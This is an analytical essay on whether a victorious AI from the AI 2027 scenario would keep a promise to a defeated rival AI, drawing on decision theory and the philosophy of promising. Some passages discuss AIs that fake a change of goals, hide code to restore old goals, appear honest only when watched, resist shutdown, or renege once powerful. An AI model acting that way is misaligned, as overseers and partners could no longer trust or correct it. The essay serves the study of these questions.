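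Functional decision theory leads to the same choice. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. When an agent considers an act, it imagines the function having that output and changes everything else in its picture of the world that depends on the output, including any accurate prediction of it. So Safer-4 compares a world where it keeps its promise with one where it would break it, and in both worlds DeepCent-2 has foreseen this correctly. It can't imagine breaking the promise after DeepCent-2 accurately predicted that it would keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory that also chooses whole policies, which makes it very close to Dai's.

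| Theory | What Safer-4 compares after its victory | Keep | Renege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Effects of the act from now on | 80 | 100 |
| Evidential | The news each act would bring, given that DeepCent-2 has disarmed | 80 | 100 |
| Updateless | Policies, as they looked before the bargain | 80 | 64 |
| Functional | Outputs of its decision procedure, in its own mind and in DeepCent-2's prediction | 80 | 64 |

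### Did the promise make any difference?

None of this requires an act in 2040 to change DeepCent-2's mind in 2028. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. When two systems compute the same function, what each does depends on that function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

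"Functional Decision Theory" distinguishes subjunctive dependence, where two systems' outputs match because they compute the same function, from ordinary correlation. Calculators in Paris and Tokyo may both be pink, but if the Paris one had been green, the Tokyo one would still be pink. The paper's main example is an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. An evidential reasoner there may give up smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes, because the lesion contains no model of the reasoner's decision.

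The case for keeping the promise to DeepCent-2 therefore holds only if DeepCent-2's cooperation depended on what Safer-4 would really do. The table shows how well each of Safer-4's two policies does against three versions of DeepCent-2.

| How DeepCent-2 decides | Safer-4 would keep | Safer-4 would renege |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only if Safer-4 would keep | 80 | 64 |
| Signs in any case | 80 | 100 |
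| Fights in any case | 64 | 64 |

Only the first version gives an updateless Safer-4 any reason to keep its promise. If DeepCent-2 would have signed anyway, because it was naive, desperate or bad at reading other AIs, then Safer-4 gained nothing by being honest, and the policy of reneging is worth 20 units more.

This is a problem for the bargain in *AI 2027*, where the two AIs don't trust each other at all and DeepCent-2 signs because it trusts the treaty AI, Consensus-1. Suppose DeepCent-2 thinks Consensus-1 is 90% likely to work. Even if it is certain that Safer-4 will cheat whenever it can, it will sign, because it expects 18 units from signing and 16 from war. An updateless Safer-4 can see that DeepCent-2 will sign anyway. Safer-4 gets 80 units if it always keeps its word and 82 on average if it reneges whenever Consensus-1 fails, so if Consensus-1 fails, it will take everything.

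Now suppose DeepCent-2 thinks Consensus-1 has only a 50% chance of working. It would expect just 10 units from a deal with a cheat, so it will sign only if it believes that Safer-4 would keep the deal without being forced to. A policy of keeping the deal is then worth 80 units again, against 64 for a policy of cheating. In the running example, Safer-4's character matters only if DeepCent-2 thinks Consensus-1 is less than 80% reliable. If DeepCent-2 put the figure above 80% in 2028, it would have signed even with an AI it knew would cheat, so an updateless Winner owes it nothing if Consensus-1 breaks down.

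The condition also explains how Yudkowsky and Soares can recommend paying the driver and still expect a powerful AI to break its promises to humanity, as they argue in the supplement to their book. Humans can't read a young AI's intentions the way Ekman reads a face. If they would trust an honest AI and a deceitful one equally, the AI's real intentions don't affect whether they help it, and functional decision theory gives it no reason to keep its promises to them.

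DeepCent-2 is better placed than humans to predict Safer-4, but how it makes the prediction also matters. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) points out that a predictor can do better than chance without modeling anyone's reasoning. If Scots tended to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tended to take two, the predictor might need to know only where the player came from. MacAskill thinks that functional decision theory, on its most natural reading, treats such a prediction as mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. By the same logic, if DeepCent-2 trusted Safer-4 because OpenBrain's earlier models had usually kept their word, a Safer-4 that followed functional decision theory could take the 20 units. DeepCent-2 would have to model Safer-4's actual reasoning about this kind of choice.

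DeepCent-2 studied Safer-4, but Safer-∞ will eventually decide whether to keep the promise, so DeepCent-2 may not be able to predict that decision. If DeepCent-2 could not model Safer-∞ in 2028, its trust did not depend on how Safer-∞ reasons. Its trust could still have depended on Safer-4's readiness to build an honest successor, but then Safer-4 has to bind that successor to the promise while DeepCent-2 is watching.

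### An agent that rewrites itself

A Safer-4 that follows causal decision theory can foresee this difficulty. During the bargaining, being trusted is worth 16 units to it. If DeepCent-2 will inspect Safer-4's code before signing, then changing that code so that Safer-4 will keep its promise will cause DeepCent-2 to trust it, and causal decision theory recommends making the change.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) works through a simpler case. A causal reasoner learns that somebody is about to copy it and that it will then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it leaves itself alone, both will defect and it will get 1. If it first makes itself cooperative, the copy will be cooperative too and it will get 2, so it makes the change. If it misses this chance and gets another after the copying, it stays as it is. Its goals are the same,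 but it reasons that changing itself will no longer change the copy.

Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT* uses that name for the agent that a causal reasoner (one that follows causal decision theory, or CDT) would build to replace itself. The successor behaves like a functional reasoner toward anyone who predicts it by examining it after the change, but still like a causal reasoner toward anyone relying on older information. The original agent chose the change for its effects, and a change made in June can't affect a prediction based on a copy made in May. It therefore had no reason to build a successor that would make sacrifices to match such predictions.

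Soares and Fallenstein show how somebody could exploit this. A researcher obtains an AI's original source code and prepares a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this and has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides. If the AI would use this chance to make itself refuse, he could tell from the original code and would not release the virus. But a causal reasoner assumes that nothing it does now can affect the copy he already has, so it expects to face the virus whether or not it rewrites itself. Once the virus is out, it would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to stop someone from making the change for it.

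Whether a Winner that began as a causal reasoner keeps its old promises therefore depends on when it changed how it reasons and what its rival based its prediction on.

| When Safer-4 rewrites itself | What DeepCent-2 relies on in July 2028 | Safer-4's choice after victory |
|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | A fresh inspection in July | Keeps the promise |
| June 2028 | A copy of Safer-4 from May | Reneges |
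| After its victory | Any inspection made before signing | Reneges, but may keep later promises |

In the second case, a competent DeepCent-2 would simulate the May copy, see that it would renege, and refuse to sign. If Safer-4 wanted the deal, it would have to persuade DeepCent-2 to look again. In the third case, Safer-4 might deal honestly with every new partner for a million years and still never give DeepCent-2 its 20 units. If humans had trained Safer-4 to reason functionally from the start, it would have no such cutoff date.

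Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a mark against causal decision theory, because a theory that advises people to abandon it as soon as possible is unlikely to be correct. They report that some causal decision theorists accept the inconsistency and call it rational. An older defense is that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents can't bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that philosophers should reject this defense, partly because accepting it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. But even if the defense fails, it doesn't follow that Safer-4 should keep its promise.

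### Good dispositions and rational acts

If DeepCent-2 can predict what Safer-4 will do, Safer-4 is better off being an AI that will keep its promise. Critics of functional decision theory generally accept this, but they deny that it makes keeping the promise rational once Safer-4 has won.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) asks readers to imagine that they can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend not to target people they can tell won't pay. Schwarz calls this insane because the blackmail has already happened, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." By the same reasoning, war is not an option for a Safer-4 that has already won, so the 64 units it would have earned by reneging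 are irrelevant.

MacAskill turns this into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows for certain what each of its options will bring should take the best one. In his example, a player must choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb, and whoever takes it will burn to death. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, who is long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she expected the player to choose the right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends the left box even though the player can see the bomb, because a player whose decision procedure chooses that box will almost never find a bomb there.

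Safer-4's position is less extreme than that of MacAskill's player, who is the victim of a freak mistake and gets nothing from having the right policy. Safer-4 has already received the benefit its policy was meant to secure, and after keeping its promise it will have 80 units, more than it could have expected from war. Someone could therefore think that MacAskill's player should take the right-hand box and still be unsure whether the hitchhiker should pay.

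*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 post on the philosophy blog Bentham's Bulldog, has an example that comes closer. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor will wake a sleeper only if she foresees that he will cut off his own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. She is right 99.9% of the time. A man who has been awake for thirty years has already gained all he can from being disposed to cut off his leg, just as Safer-4 has already gained all it can from being disposed to keep its promise. Few people will think he should cut off his leg.

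Many of the same people will think the hitchhiker should pay, probably because the driver saved his life and is waiting for her money, while nobody wants the leg. Yudkowsky and Soares notice these moral overtones and use them to argue that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. But the comparison also weakens their best example. If people approve of paying the driver out of gratitude or honesty, their approval is weak evidence of what a purely selfish agent should do, and DeepCent-2 can't count on a Winner having either quality.

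Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory mainly on the grounds that agents that follow it end up with more. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents are counted. Among all the AIs that might negotiate with a perceptive DeepCent-2, those that would keep their promise average 80 units and those that would break it average 64. Among AIs that have already won and can break a promise they made, those that break it get 100 and those that keep it get 80. A reader objected that when prediction is good, agents rarely end up in situations where breaking the promise gets them more. Schwarz granted that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks it is better to judge a theory by how well it does in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. He admits that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees.

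The critics also doubt that functional decision theory is complete enough to guide decisions. To evaluate reneging, Safer-4 has to imagine that its decision function has an output it may not have, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Nobody has a settled account of what else would then be true. MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever an ordinary one shows a minus. Whether it does the same sums depends on what people there mean by the sign. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing the algorithm of one version of the language model Claude would count as changing the next version's.

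Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they lack a full account, but they think the gap is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. A reader of the Bentham's Bulldog post proposed testing whether learning one program's output makes it easier to work out the other's, and the foreign calculator passes this test. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tries to define what it means to intervene on a logical fact, using Parfit's hitchhiker as its example. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in a leading philosophy journal, defends the theory with new counterexamples to its rivals. According to Bentham's Bulldog, though, Levinstein doesn't accept the theory, and perhaps no academic decision theorist does.

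DeepCent-2 needs to know which decision theory Safer-4 follows, not which one is correct. It could also rely on Safer-4's values instead of its decision theory. Schwarz says that if he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal reasoner that cares about others. If Safer-4 were a causal reasoner that valued keeping its word at more than 20 units, it would keep its promise, and neither causal decision theorists nor their critics would call that irrational.

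### How much an AI should settle in advance

DeepCent-2 probably can't rely on every superintelligence becoming updateless simply by being intelligent, because being updateless has a drawback. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best when it knew less, so if it misjudged the world then, it may be stuck with a foolish policy. An agent can compromise by letting only some kinds of information change its plans, but there is no general rule for choosing the right kinds. Nor can it learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

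Defenders reply that updateless agents do learn, because they use new information whenever their earlier selves would have wanted them to. This is true, but the earlier self still has to decide which information to use before seeing it, and AIs that start with different beliefs may decide differently. Competition might not push them toward the same answer either. Agents that rely entirely on their early beliefs risk ruin when those beliefs are wrong, and agents that always adapt risk being exploited by rivals who expect it.

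Even a thoroughly updateless Safer-4 might not pay the full 20 units it promised. DeepCent-2 can expect 16 units from war, so it gains by signing even if it foresees that Safer-4 will hand over only 17. Safer-4 would then keep 83 units instead of 80. The argument for keeping the promise therefore supports paying only as much as it took to get DeepCent-2 to sign, which may be less than Safer-4 promised.

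DeepCent-2 could protect itself by sometimes refusing to sign with an AI that it expects to give less than promised. If DeepCent-2 refused and fought one time in six, Safer-4 would average slightly less than 80 units by breaking its promise and would do better to keep it in full. Each refusal would leave DeepCent-2 only one unit worse off, since it would get 16 from war instead of 17. But DeepCent-2 would have to stick to this policy when it was time to refuse, and a causal DeepCent-2 would sign and take the 17.

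Both sides now have a reason to fix their policies early. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether a rival created their predicament on purpose. Such an agent gives way to anyone who has firmly committed to an aggressive demand, because fighting would be worse. Each side therefore wants to commit first, and Kokotajlo warns that commitments made too soon can be disastrous. Suppose Safer-4 binds itself to accept no less than 83 of the 100 units, and DeepCent-2 binds itself to accept no less than 35. Either demand would succeed against a rival that gave way, but together they total 118 units, so the AIs fight and destroy 20.

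Thinking harder may not help an AI, because if it studies its rival and discovers that the rival has already committed, it will be the one to give way. It may therefore prefer to commit before it finds out what the rival has done. An updateless Winner is trustworthy because it can hold to a policy it chose in advance, but the same ability lets it hold to an unreasonable demand.

Some defenders of updateless reasoning think that capable agents would avoid such races by punishing bullies, as DeepCent-2 might punish underpayment. Each would aim for a fair split and fight just often enough to make greed unprofitable. This works if they agree on what is fair. If Safer-4 thinks 80 to 20 is fair and DeepCent-2 thinks 70 to 30 is, each will see the other as the bully. Greater intelligence helps both AIs find agreements, but also tricks. This problem doesn't arise in *AI 2027* because the two AIs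 calculate a split that both accept.

However they reach the deal, a Winner will have years to look back at it and may find reasons to think its promise made no difference. For example, DeepCent-2's records might show that it trusted Consensus-1 completely, or that China was about to collapse and DeepCent-2 would have signed anything. If an updateless Safer-4 found convincing evidence of this, it could renege without abandoning its principles, and because it would gain 20 units by reneging, it would have a motive to be convinced. DeepCent-2 would be wise to leave proof, before it disarms, that it would have fought an AI it expected to cheat.

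## Philosophy of promising: the advantage of being a promise-keeper

A Winner might keep its promise because it has a settled tendency to keep promises, whichever decision theory it follows. Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition, and others may be able to detect it before they make a deal. Philosophers disagree about whether an honest disposition benefits the agent that has it, and about whether an agent that has already received the benefits should still act on the disposition.

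### Hobbes's answer to the Fool

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described someone very like the Winner in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). A character he calls the Fool accepts that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that breaking them is unjust. But the Fool asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially when it gains a man so much that he can ignore other people's blame and even "the power of other men". One example is an heir who kills his father, the king, to take the throne.

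Hobbes argues that it is unreasonable to break a covenant once the other party has performed, or when some power can enforce it. He leaves aside covenants where neither side has any security that the other will perform, because he thinks those bind nobody. He says people should judge a choice by what they could foresee, so a reckless betrayal doesn't become wise because it happens to succeed. He also thinks that nobody can survive alone without a government, so everyone needs allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can stay among them only as long as they misjudge him, and he can't count on that. Hobbes adds that a rebel can't reasonably expect to seize a throne, and that if he succeeds, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

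Hobbes's answer to the Fool is a good one for an AI that has not yet won. But after victory, Safer-4 can foresee that betrayal will succeed, and it needs no allies. Hobbes could overlook this case because he thought people were naturally about equal in power, so no one would ever be as safe as the Fool imagines.

Later readers have looked for a stronger reply. Robson (2015) suggests that the Fool risks coming to see everyone else as so untrustworthy that he can't bear it, but a superintelligence might not mind. According to lecture notes on the University of Texas website, Hobbes agrees with the Fool that keeping a covenant can sometimes be against a person's interest. Hobbes thinks the person should usually keep it anyway. If so, the reason must be something other than the profit from that particular act.

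### How well DeepCent-2 must read Safer-4

The philosopher David Gauthier looked for the reason to keep promises in a person's character. His book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two dispositions. A "straightforward maximizer" always does whatever will get it the most. A "constrained maximizer" keeps fair and mutually useful agreements even when cheating would get it more, but only with those it expects to do the same.

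Sobel explains in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* that Gauthier weighs two arguments about agents whose characters are completely visible. The first favors straightforward maximizers, because an agent does at least as well by cheating as by cooperating, whatever the others do. Gauthier prefers the second, which takes into account that others treat an agent differently when they can see its character. On this argument, constrained maximizers do better because they get offers that straightforward maximizers don't.

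Real people are neither transparent nor opaque, so Gauthier calls them "translucent" and works out how translucent they need to be. Suppose a person gets 1 for cheating a cooperator, c if both cooperate, d if neither does, and 0 for being cheated. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognize each other, and e the chance that one of them falls for a cheat. Being a constrained maximizer is better when

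p/e > (1 − d)/(c − d) + (1 − r)d / [r(c − d)].

If c is 2/3, d is 1/3 and half the population is constrained, recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If only a tenth is constrained, it has to be more than eleven times as likely, so honesty is harder to sustain when it is rare.

The bargain between the AIs is simpler because DeepCent-2 disarms first, so only DeepCent-2 can be cheated. Suppose DeepCent-2 reads Safer-4's disposition correctly with probability q, and signs only if it believes Safer-4 is a promise-keeper. If it doesn't sign, there is war, and Safer-4 gets 64 units. If Safer-4 is a keeper, it gets 80 units when DeepCent-2 reads it correctly and 64 otherwise, an average of 64 + 16q. If Safer-4 is a breaker, it gets 64 when DeepCent-2 reads it correctly and 100 otherwise, an average of 100 − 36q. The two averages are equal when 52q = 36, so being a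 keeper is better only if q is above about 69%.

By the same reasoning, the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker story needs to predict only slightly better than a coin toss. DeepCent-2 has to be more accurate the more Safer-4 promises. It needs to be at least about 65% accurate for a promise of 17 units, 86% for 30 and 100% for 36. A larger promise makes DeepCent-2 more willing to sign, but it also makes an honest disposition less advantageous for Safer-4.

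These figures assume that DeepCent-2 acts on what it sees. But it needs to be 80% sure of getting its 20 units, and one favorable reading may not be enough if it started out suspicious. The last column of the table shows how sure it must already have been that Safer-4 was honest for a favorable reading to make it 80% sure.

| Accuracy of the reading | A keeper expects | A breaker expects | Prior confidence needed |
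|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72 | 82 | 80% |
| 70% | 75.2 | 74.8 | 63% |
| 80% | 76.8 | 71.2 | 50% |
| 90% | 78.4 | 67.6 | 31% |
| 99% | 79.8 | 64.4 | 4% |

If DeepCent-2 starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that Safer-4 is honest, its reading of Safer-4 has to be about 97% accurate before it will sign. An honest Safer-4 therefore suffers from the bad reputation of AIs in general.

The accuracy of detection isn't fixed, either, because a promise-breaker has good reason to improve its disguise, and DeepCent-2 knows this. Franssen (1994) finds in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's argument fails as an account of strategic choice. The argument may apply only to one agent joining a population of simple rule-followers, who don't choose their strategies rationally, and DeepCent-2 is not a simple rule-follower.

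Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates only with those who share its disposition, so it might also decide that it owes DeepCent-2 nothing. DeepCent-2 has admitted that it wants power, and its disarmament proves little about its character, since it expected Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. DeepCent-2 would be safer with an AI that keeps its word to anyone who has kept their side of the deal, even those who would have cheated given the chance.

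### After the benefit has arrived

Even if Safer-4 does better by being a promise-keeper, it may not be rational for it to keep this promise once it has won. In an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer move him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". If he is right, it might be rational for Safer-4 to turn itself into a promise-keeper but irrational for it to hand over the 20 units.

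DeepCent-2 only needs Safer-4 to hand over the promised share, whether or not doing so is rational. But an AI that keeps improving its own reasoning will look for mistakes and correct them. If keeping the promise is a mistake, every improvement could lead Safer-4 to break it, whereas if keeping it is rational, Safer-4 can become much more intelligent without finding a reason to stop.

Gregory Kavka's "The Toxin Puzzle" (1983) raises a further difficulty. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and if it finds it, the money will be in their bank account the next morning, before it is time to drink. They can then change their mind and keep the money. Kavka thinks a rational person can't win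 the money, because nobody can sincerely intend to do something they know they will have no reason to do.

An AI that judges each act on its merits has the same problem. It can't earn DeepCent-2's trust just by deciding to be honest, because it knows it will have no reason to keep its promise after it wins, and a good enough inspection would show that it doesn't intend to. It would have to change how it makes decisions, or what it wants.

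Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) proposes "resolute choice", in which an agent chooses the best plan and carries it out unless something happens that it had not allowed for. A "sophisticated" agent instead predicts what it will want later and plans around that. A sophisticated Safer-4 expects to break its promise, so it needs an enforcer. If building that enforcer, Consensus-1, takes five units, a sophisticated Safer-4 ends up with 75 units and a resolute one with 80, provided DeepCent-2 can see that it is resolute.

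One objection is that the plan has already brought its benefits by the time Safer-4 has to hand over the stars it promised. McClennen's supporters can answer that nothing has changed, because Safer-4 knew in 2028 that it would probably win and would then be tempted to break its promise, and it chose the plan anyway. This answer does not cover surprises, and Safer-4 may learn a great deal between 2028 and the day the stars are due.

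Gauthier later suggested another test in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). An agent should carry out its plan if it will still do better that way than if it had never adopted the plan. Safer-4 should therefore keep its promise, because doing so leaves it with 80 units and it would have expected 64 without a bargain. By the same test, someone who has won Kavka's million should drink the toxin, since a fortune and a day's illness are better than neither. An AI that followed this test would keep a promise like Safer-4's, but it usually wouldn't carry out a threat that had failed, because doing so would leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat.

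Schwarz's objection to functional decision theory, that war is no longer an option, applies to this test too. By 2013, Gauthier himself had given up the idea that rational agents constrain the pursuit of their own gain, and argued instead that rationality aims at outcomes that are good for everyone involved.

This dispute doesn't arise if Safer-4 values keeping its word at more than 20 units, since even a straightforward maximizer would then pay.

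### Changing what an AI wants

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that changes its own goals to win trust. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with broad abilities like a person's, and a utility function is a complete statement of what an agent values and how much. The paper begins with a story about an AGI that wants only paperclips. When it reaches roughly human intelligence, its worried programmers consider switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but it realizes that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would probably expect this. So it changes its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. The change serves even its original goal, because it will make more paperclips if it survives. Years later, it no longer wants to turn everyone into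 paperclips, even though it has become powerful enough to do so.

An AGI will usually change its goals in this way only if it expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. Miller and colleagues add that an AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would probably keep its goals unchanged. Safer-4 would therefore have to make the change while DeepCent-2 could still hurt it.

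It also matters what Safer-4 changes. Suppose it starts to care about DeepCent-2's units, valuing each one w times as much as its own. After victory, keeping the promise is worth 80 + 20w to it, and taking everything is worth 100. If w is less than 1, it still takes everything, and if w is more than 1, it prefers to give everything away. The result changes if each extra unit matters less to a party that already has many. If the value of a share rises with its logarithm, a weight of 0.25 makes Safer-4 prefer exactly the 80 to 20 split. But DeepCent-2 can't be sure how Safer-4 will value distant stars, so it should prefer a simpler change, such as a penalty of more than 20 units for breaking the promise. Miller and colleagues suggest a change of this kind, in which the AGI comes to dislike breaking its word.

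They don't think an AGI would make itself honest about everything. In one example, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the AGI can't lie, it will tell the enemy when the castle is strong, so the enemy can infer from its silence that the castle is weak and destroy it. If everyone knows the AGI can lie, the enemy is never sure how strong the castle is and only raids the fields, which may be better for the AGI on average. An AGI might therefore bind itself to particular promises and still lie about other things. DeepCent-2 could catch Safer-4 in a lie and still have good reason to trust its promise.

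A good reputation is less reassuring when an AGI can change its own goals. After cheating one partner, it can visibly rewrite itself so that the next partner will trust it, which means it loses less by cheating. But once everyone knows that Safer-4 could bind itself, refusing to do so suggests that it plans to cheat.

Judged by its old goals, Safer-4 would do even better if it only seemed to change them. Or it might change them sincerely but leave a hidden virus to restore the old ones after it wins. The AGI in the story worries that its former self did this and then tampered with its memories. It spends a lot of computing power looking for the virus and briefly considers destroying itself in case there is one. DeepCent-2 would have the same worry and less access to the code.

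*Honorable AI* (Hänni, 2025) relies on honesty instead. Hänni imagines people finding a trustworthy AI of about human ability before anyone has built a superintelligence, and offering it half the universe. In return, it must promise to prevent all other AGI projects for a thousand years, disturb human life as little as possible, and then leave with its half. Once it promises, they set it free and let it grow.

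Hänni thinks an AI would keep such a promise if it never lies, can make itself into an agent that will do a given thing, and can tell whether that change has worked. When asked whether it will do its part of the deal, this AI would rather say yes, because the deal is better for it than no deal. It can say yes only if that is true, so it first makes itself into an agent that will keep the promise.

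The humans have to find an AI that doesn't lie, though they don't have to predict what a superintelligence will do. Hänni expects finding an honest AI to be hard, because AIs that look honorable after training on tests of integrity would "overwhelmingly not actually act honorably" when it mattered. Hänni would rather create many AIs and choose among them by reading what they write to one another when they don't know anyone is watching. One commenter is more optimistic, because researchers can put the same AI in thousands of strange situations without it remembering the earlier ones, which they can't do with people. But an AI that suspects someone is looking for honest AIs has a reason to appear honest.

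An AI of this kind would also be easy to exploit if it accepted every offer better than nothing. A kidnapper could make it promise half its income forever. Hänni therefore wants it to have a policy of refusing unfair offers, which requires some idea of what is fair.

### Whether honor would survive growth

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would have anything like honor. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* they compare honor to curiosity. An AI that benefits from learning will explore its surroundings, but it doesn't need to enjoy murder mysteries. Likewise, it can be reliable without a sense of honor, which they regard as an accident of human evolution. The scope of honor varies between cultures and often excludes strangers, and some people have chosen death over dishonor, which doesn't help them have more descendants.

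They don't expect AI training to produce the same accident. Even if developers trained an AI on many examples of people keeping their word, and the training had a lasting effect, they think the AI would end up wanting something strange that only resembles promise-keeping. They compare this to people's love of ice cream, which comes from tastes that evolved for other reasons. A weaker AI might still keep its deals, because its training to talk like an honorable person would shape much of what it does, but they expect this to fail in a superintelligence.

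This is a strong argument against trusting an AI whose goals nobody chose, such as DeepCent-2. It is weaker against Safer-4, because *AI 2027* assumes that OpenBrain's training succeeded. If OpenBrain can make an AI want thriving colonies, it can presumably make one value promises. But it would have to try, and it would have trouble checking whether it had succeeded. Its researchers developed the training for Safer-2 by reading many models' thoughts and comparing them with the written specification. Humans could no longer read Safer-3's thoughts, and AIs wrote most of the safety case for Safer-4. At no stage could the researchers observe how a model decided what it owed to a rival it had already defeated.

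In an appendix to *AI 2027*, Agent-3, a predecessor of the treacherous Agent-4, starts out honest. Training on difficult tasks then rewards it for getting results, and it gradually redefines honesty so that a convenient turn of phrase doesn't count as a lie. It ends up honest only about things that the training process can verify. Safer-4 might similarly redefine a promise, coming to believe that it is binding only while both sides could still fight.

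Hänni is more hopeful that a promise could survive. As an AI grows, it might become less honorable toward new partners but still keep the promises it has already made, which is all DeepCent-2 needs. Hänni also thinks preserving one's character through careful self-improvement is much easier than building a trustworthy new mind. But most people would fail to preserve theirs if they could suddenly enhance themselves, and might end up seeing their friends and family as they now see ants. Hänni's AI can limit this danger by growing only a little, since a person who thought a hundred times faster and could copy themselves might be able to do the job. Safer-4 can't do this, because it becomes the ever-improving Safer-∞ within about a year, and the payment is due much later.

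In the comments on *Honorable AI*, TsviBT argues that a wiser AI would be right to break some old promises. The example is a promise to give part of the universe to the Baby-Eaters, imaginary aliens who eat their own young. Someone who later became strong enough to take it back could save a great many babies by doing so. TsviBT expects a sensible agent to be honest with those who can detect lies, to seem honest to those who can't, and to review its commitments once it is more intelligent.

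Hänni answers that members of a community who lie about their policies can't think and plan together, and that an agent known to honor even partners who can't read its mind will get more offers. Hänni also suspects that most aliens would do little active harm, so the main loss from keeping a promise to them would be the resources. DeepCent-2 seems more like these aliens than like a Baby-Eater, since it wants to do research among distant stars. But Safer-4 cares about flourishing people, and 20 units of space could hold enormous numbers of them, so its good values give it a motive to renege that a less caring AI wouldn't have. DeepCent-2 should ask whether Safer-4's values are good and also how much weight it gives to promises compared with good outcomes.

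### Whose promise it is

Safer-4 answers to the Oversight Committee, so it is unclear who has promised DeepCent-2 its share. Hobbes discusses a master who orders his servant to give money to a stranger. If the servant doesn't pay, he wrongs the master, whom he had agreed to obey. The stranger loses the money, but the servant owed him nothing. If Safer-4 is only the committee's servant, then it wrongs nobody by obeying an order to stop, and any wrong is the committee's.

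The committee has probably made a promise. The President knew the real terms before the United States agreed to the treaty, and accepted the benefits. The committee also can't use DeepCent-2's misalignment as an excuse, because DeepCent-2 admitted it at the start. Hobbes, discussing people who think they may break their word to heretics, argues that a fault serious enough to cancel an agreement should have prevented them from making it.

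Safer-4 also negotiated the terms and made the promise itself. On the usual view, which Hobbes shares, only the person who received a promise can release someone from it. If the committee ordered Safer-4 to break its promise, Safer-4 would then have two conflicting obligations, and what it did would depend on which one it was trained to put first. In *AI 2027*, the Spec ranks the committee's formal orders above those of individual project leaders, so one executive couldn't cancel the deal alone. The full committee could order Safer-4 to break the deal, or change the Spec so that promises to rival AIs no longer count.

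*AI 2027* gives DeepCent-2 other reasons to worry. OpenBrain secretly instructs the public version of Safer-4 to improve people's opinion of AI. The superintelligent advisers that people later carry on their phones answer honestly "except on certain topics". Safer-4 also helps design a decoy treaty that deceives the Chinese government. Safer-4 seems to be strictly honest with the people it serves and less honest with everyone else, including DeepCent-2.

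Real AI companies publish documents like the Spec, which differ on how far honesty extends and who can override it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models comes close to an absolute ban on lying, and applies it to anyone the model deals with. Under OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025, models were not to mislead users by default, but explicit instructions could override this. Under a rule like Anthropic's, Safer-4 couldn't make DeepCent-2 a promise that it meant to break. But a ban on lying mainly governs what an AI says at the time. If Safer-4 sincerely intended in 2028 to pay and changed its mind in 2040, it never lied. The rule protects DeepCent-2 fully only if Safer-4 also has the second trait in Hänni's account, the ability to make itself do what it says it will do.

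An honest Safer-4 would also have to warn DeepCent-2 that its overseers might order it to break the promise, so DeepCent-2 would have to predict their behavior too. If DeepCent-2 is 90% sure that Safer-4 will want to keep the promise and, independently, 90% sure that the humans will let it, it can be 81% sure of getting its 20 units, just above the 80% it needs. The humans are harder to predict because different people may be in charge by the time Safer-4 has to hand over the stars. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee gives up its power to Congress and the public or seizes control for itself. Either way, the people then in charge may feel no obligation to honor a secret deal from 2028.

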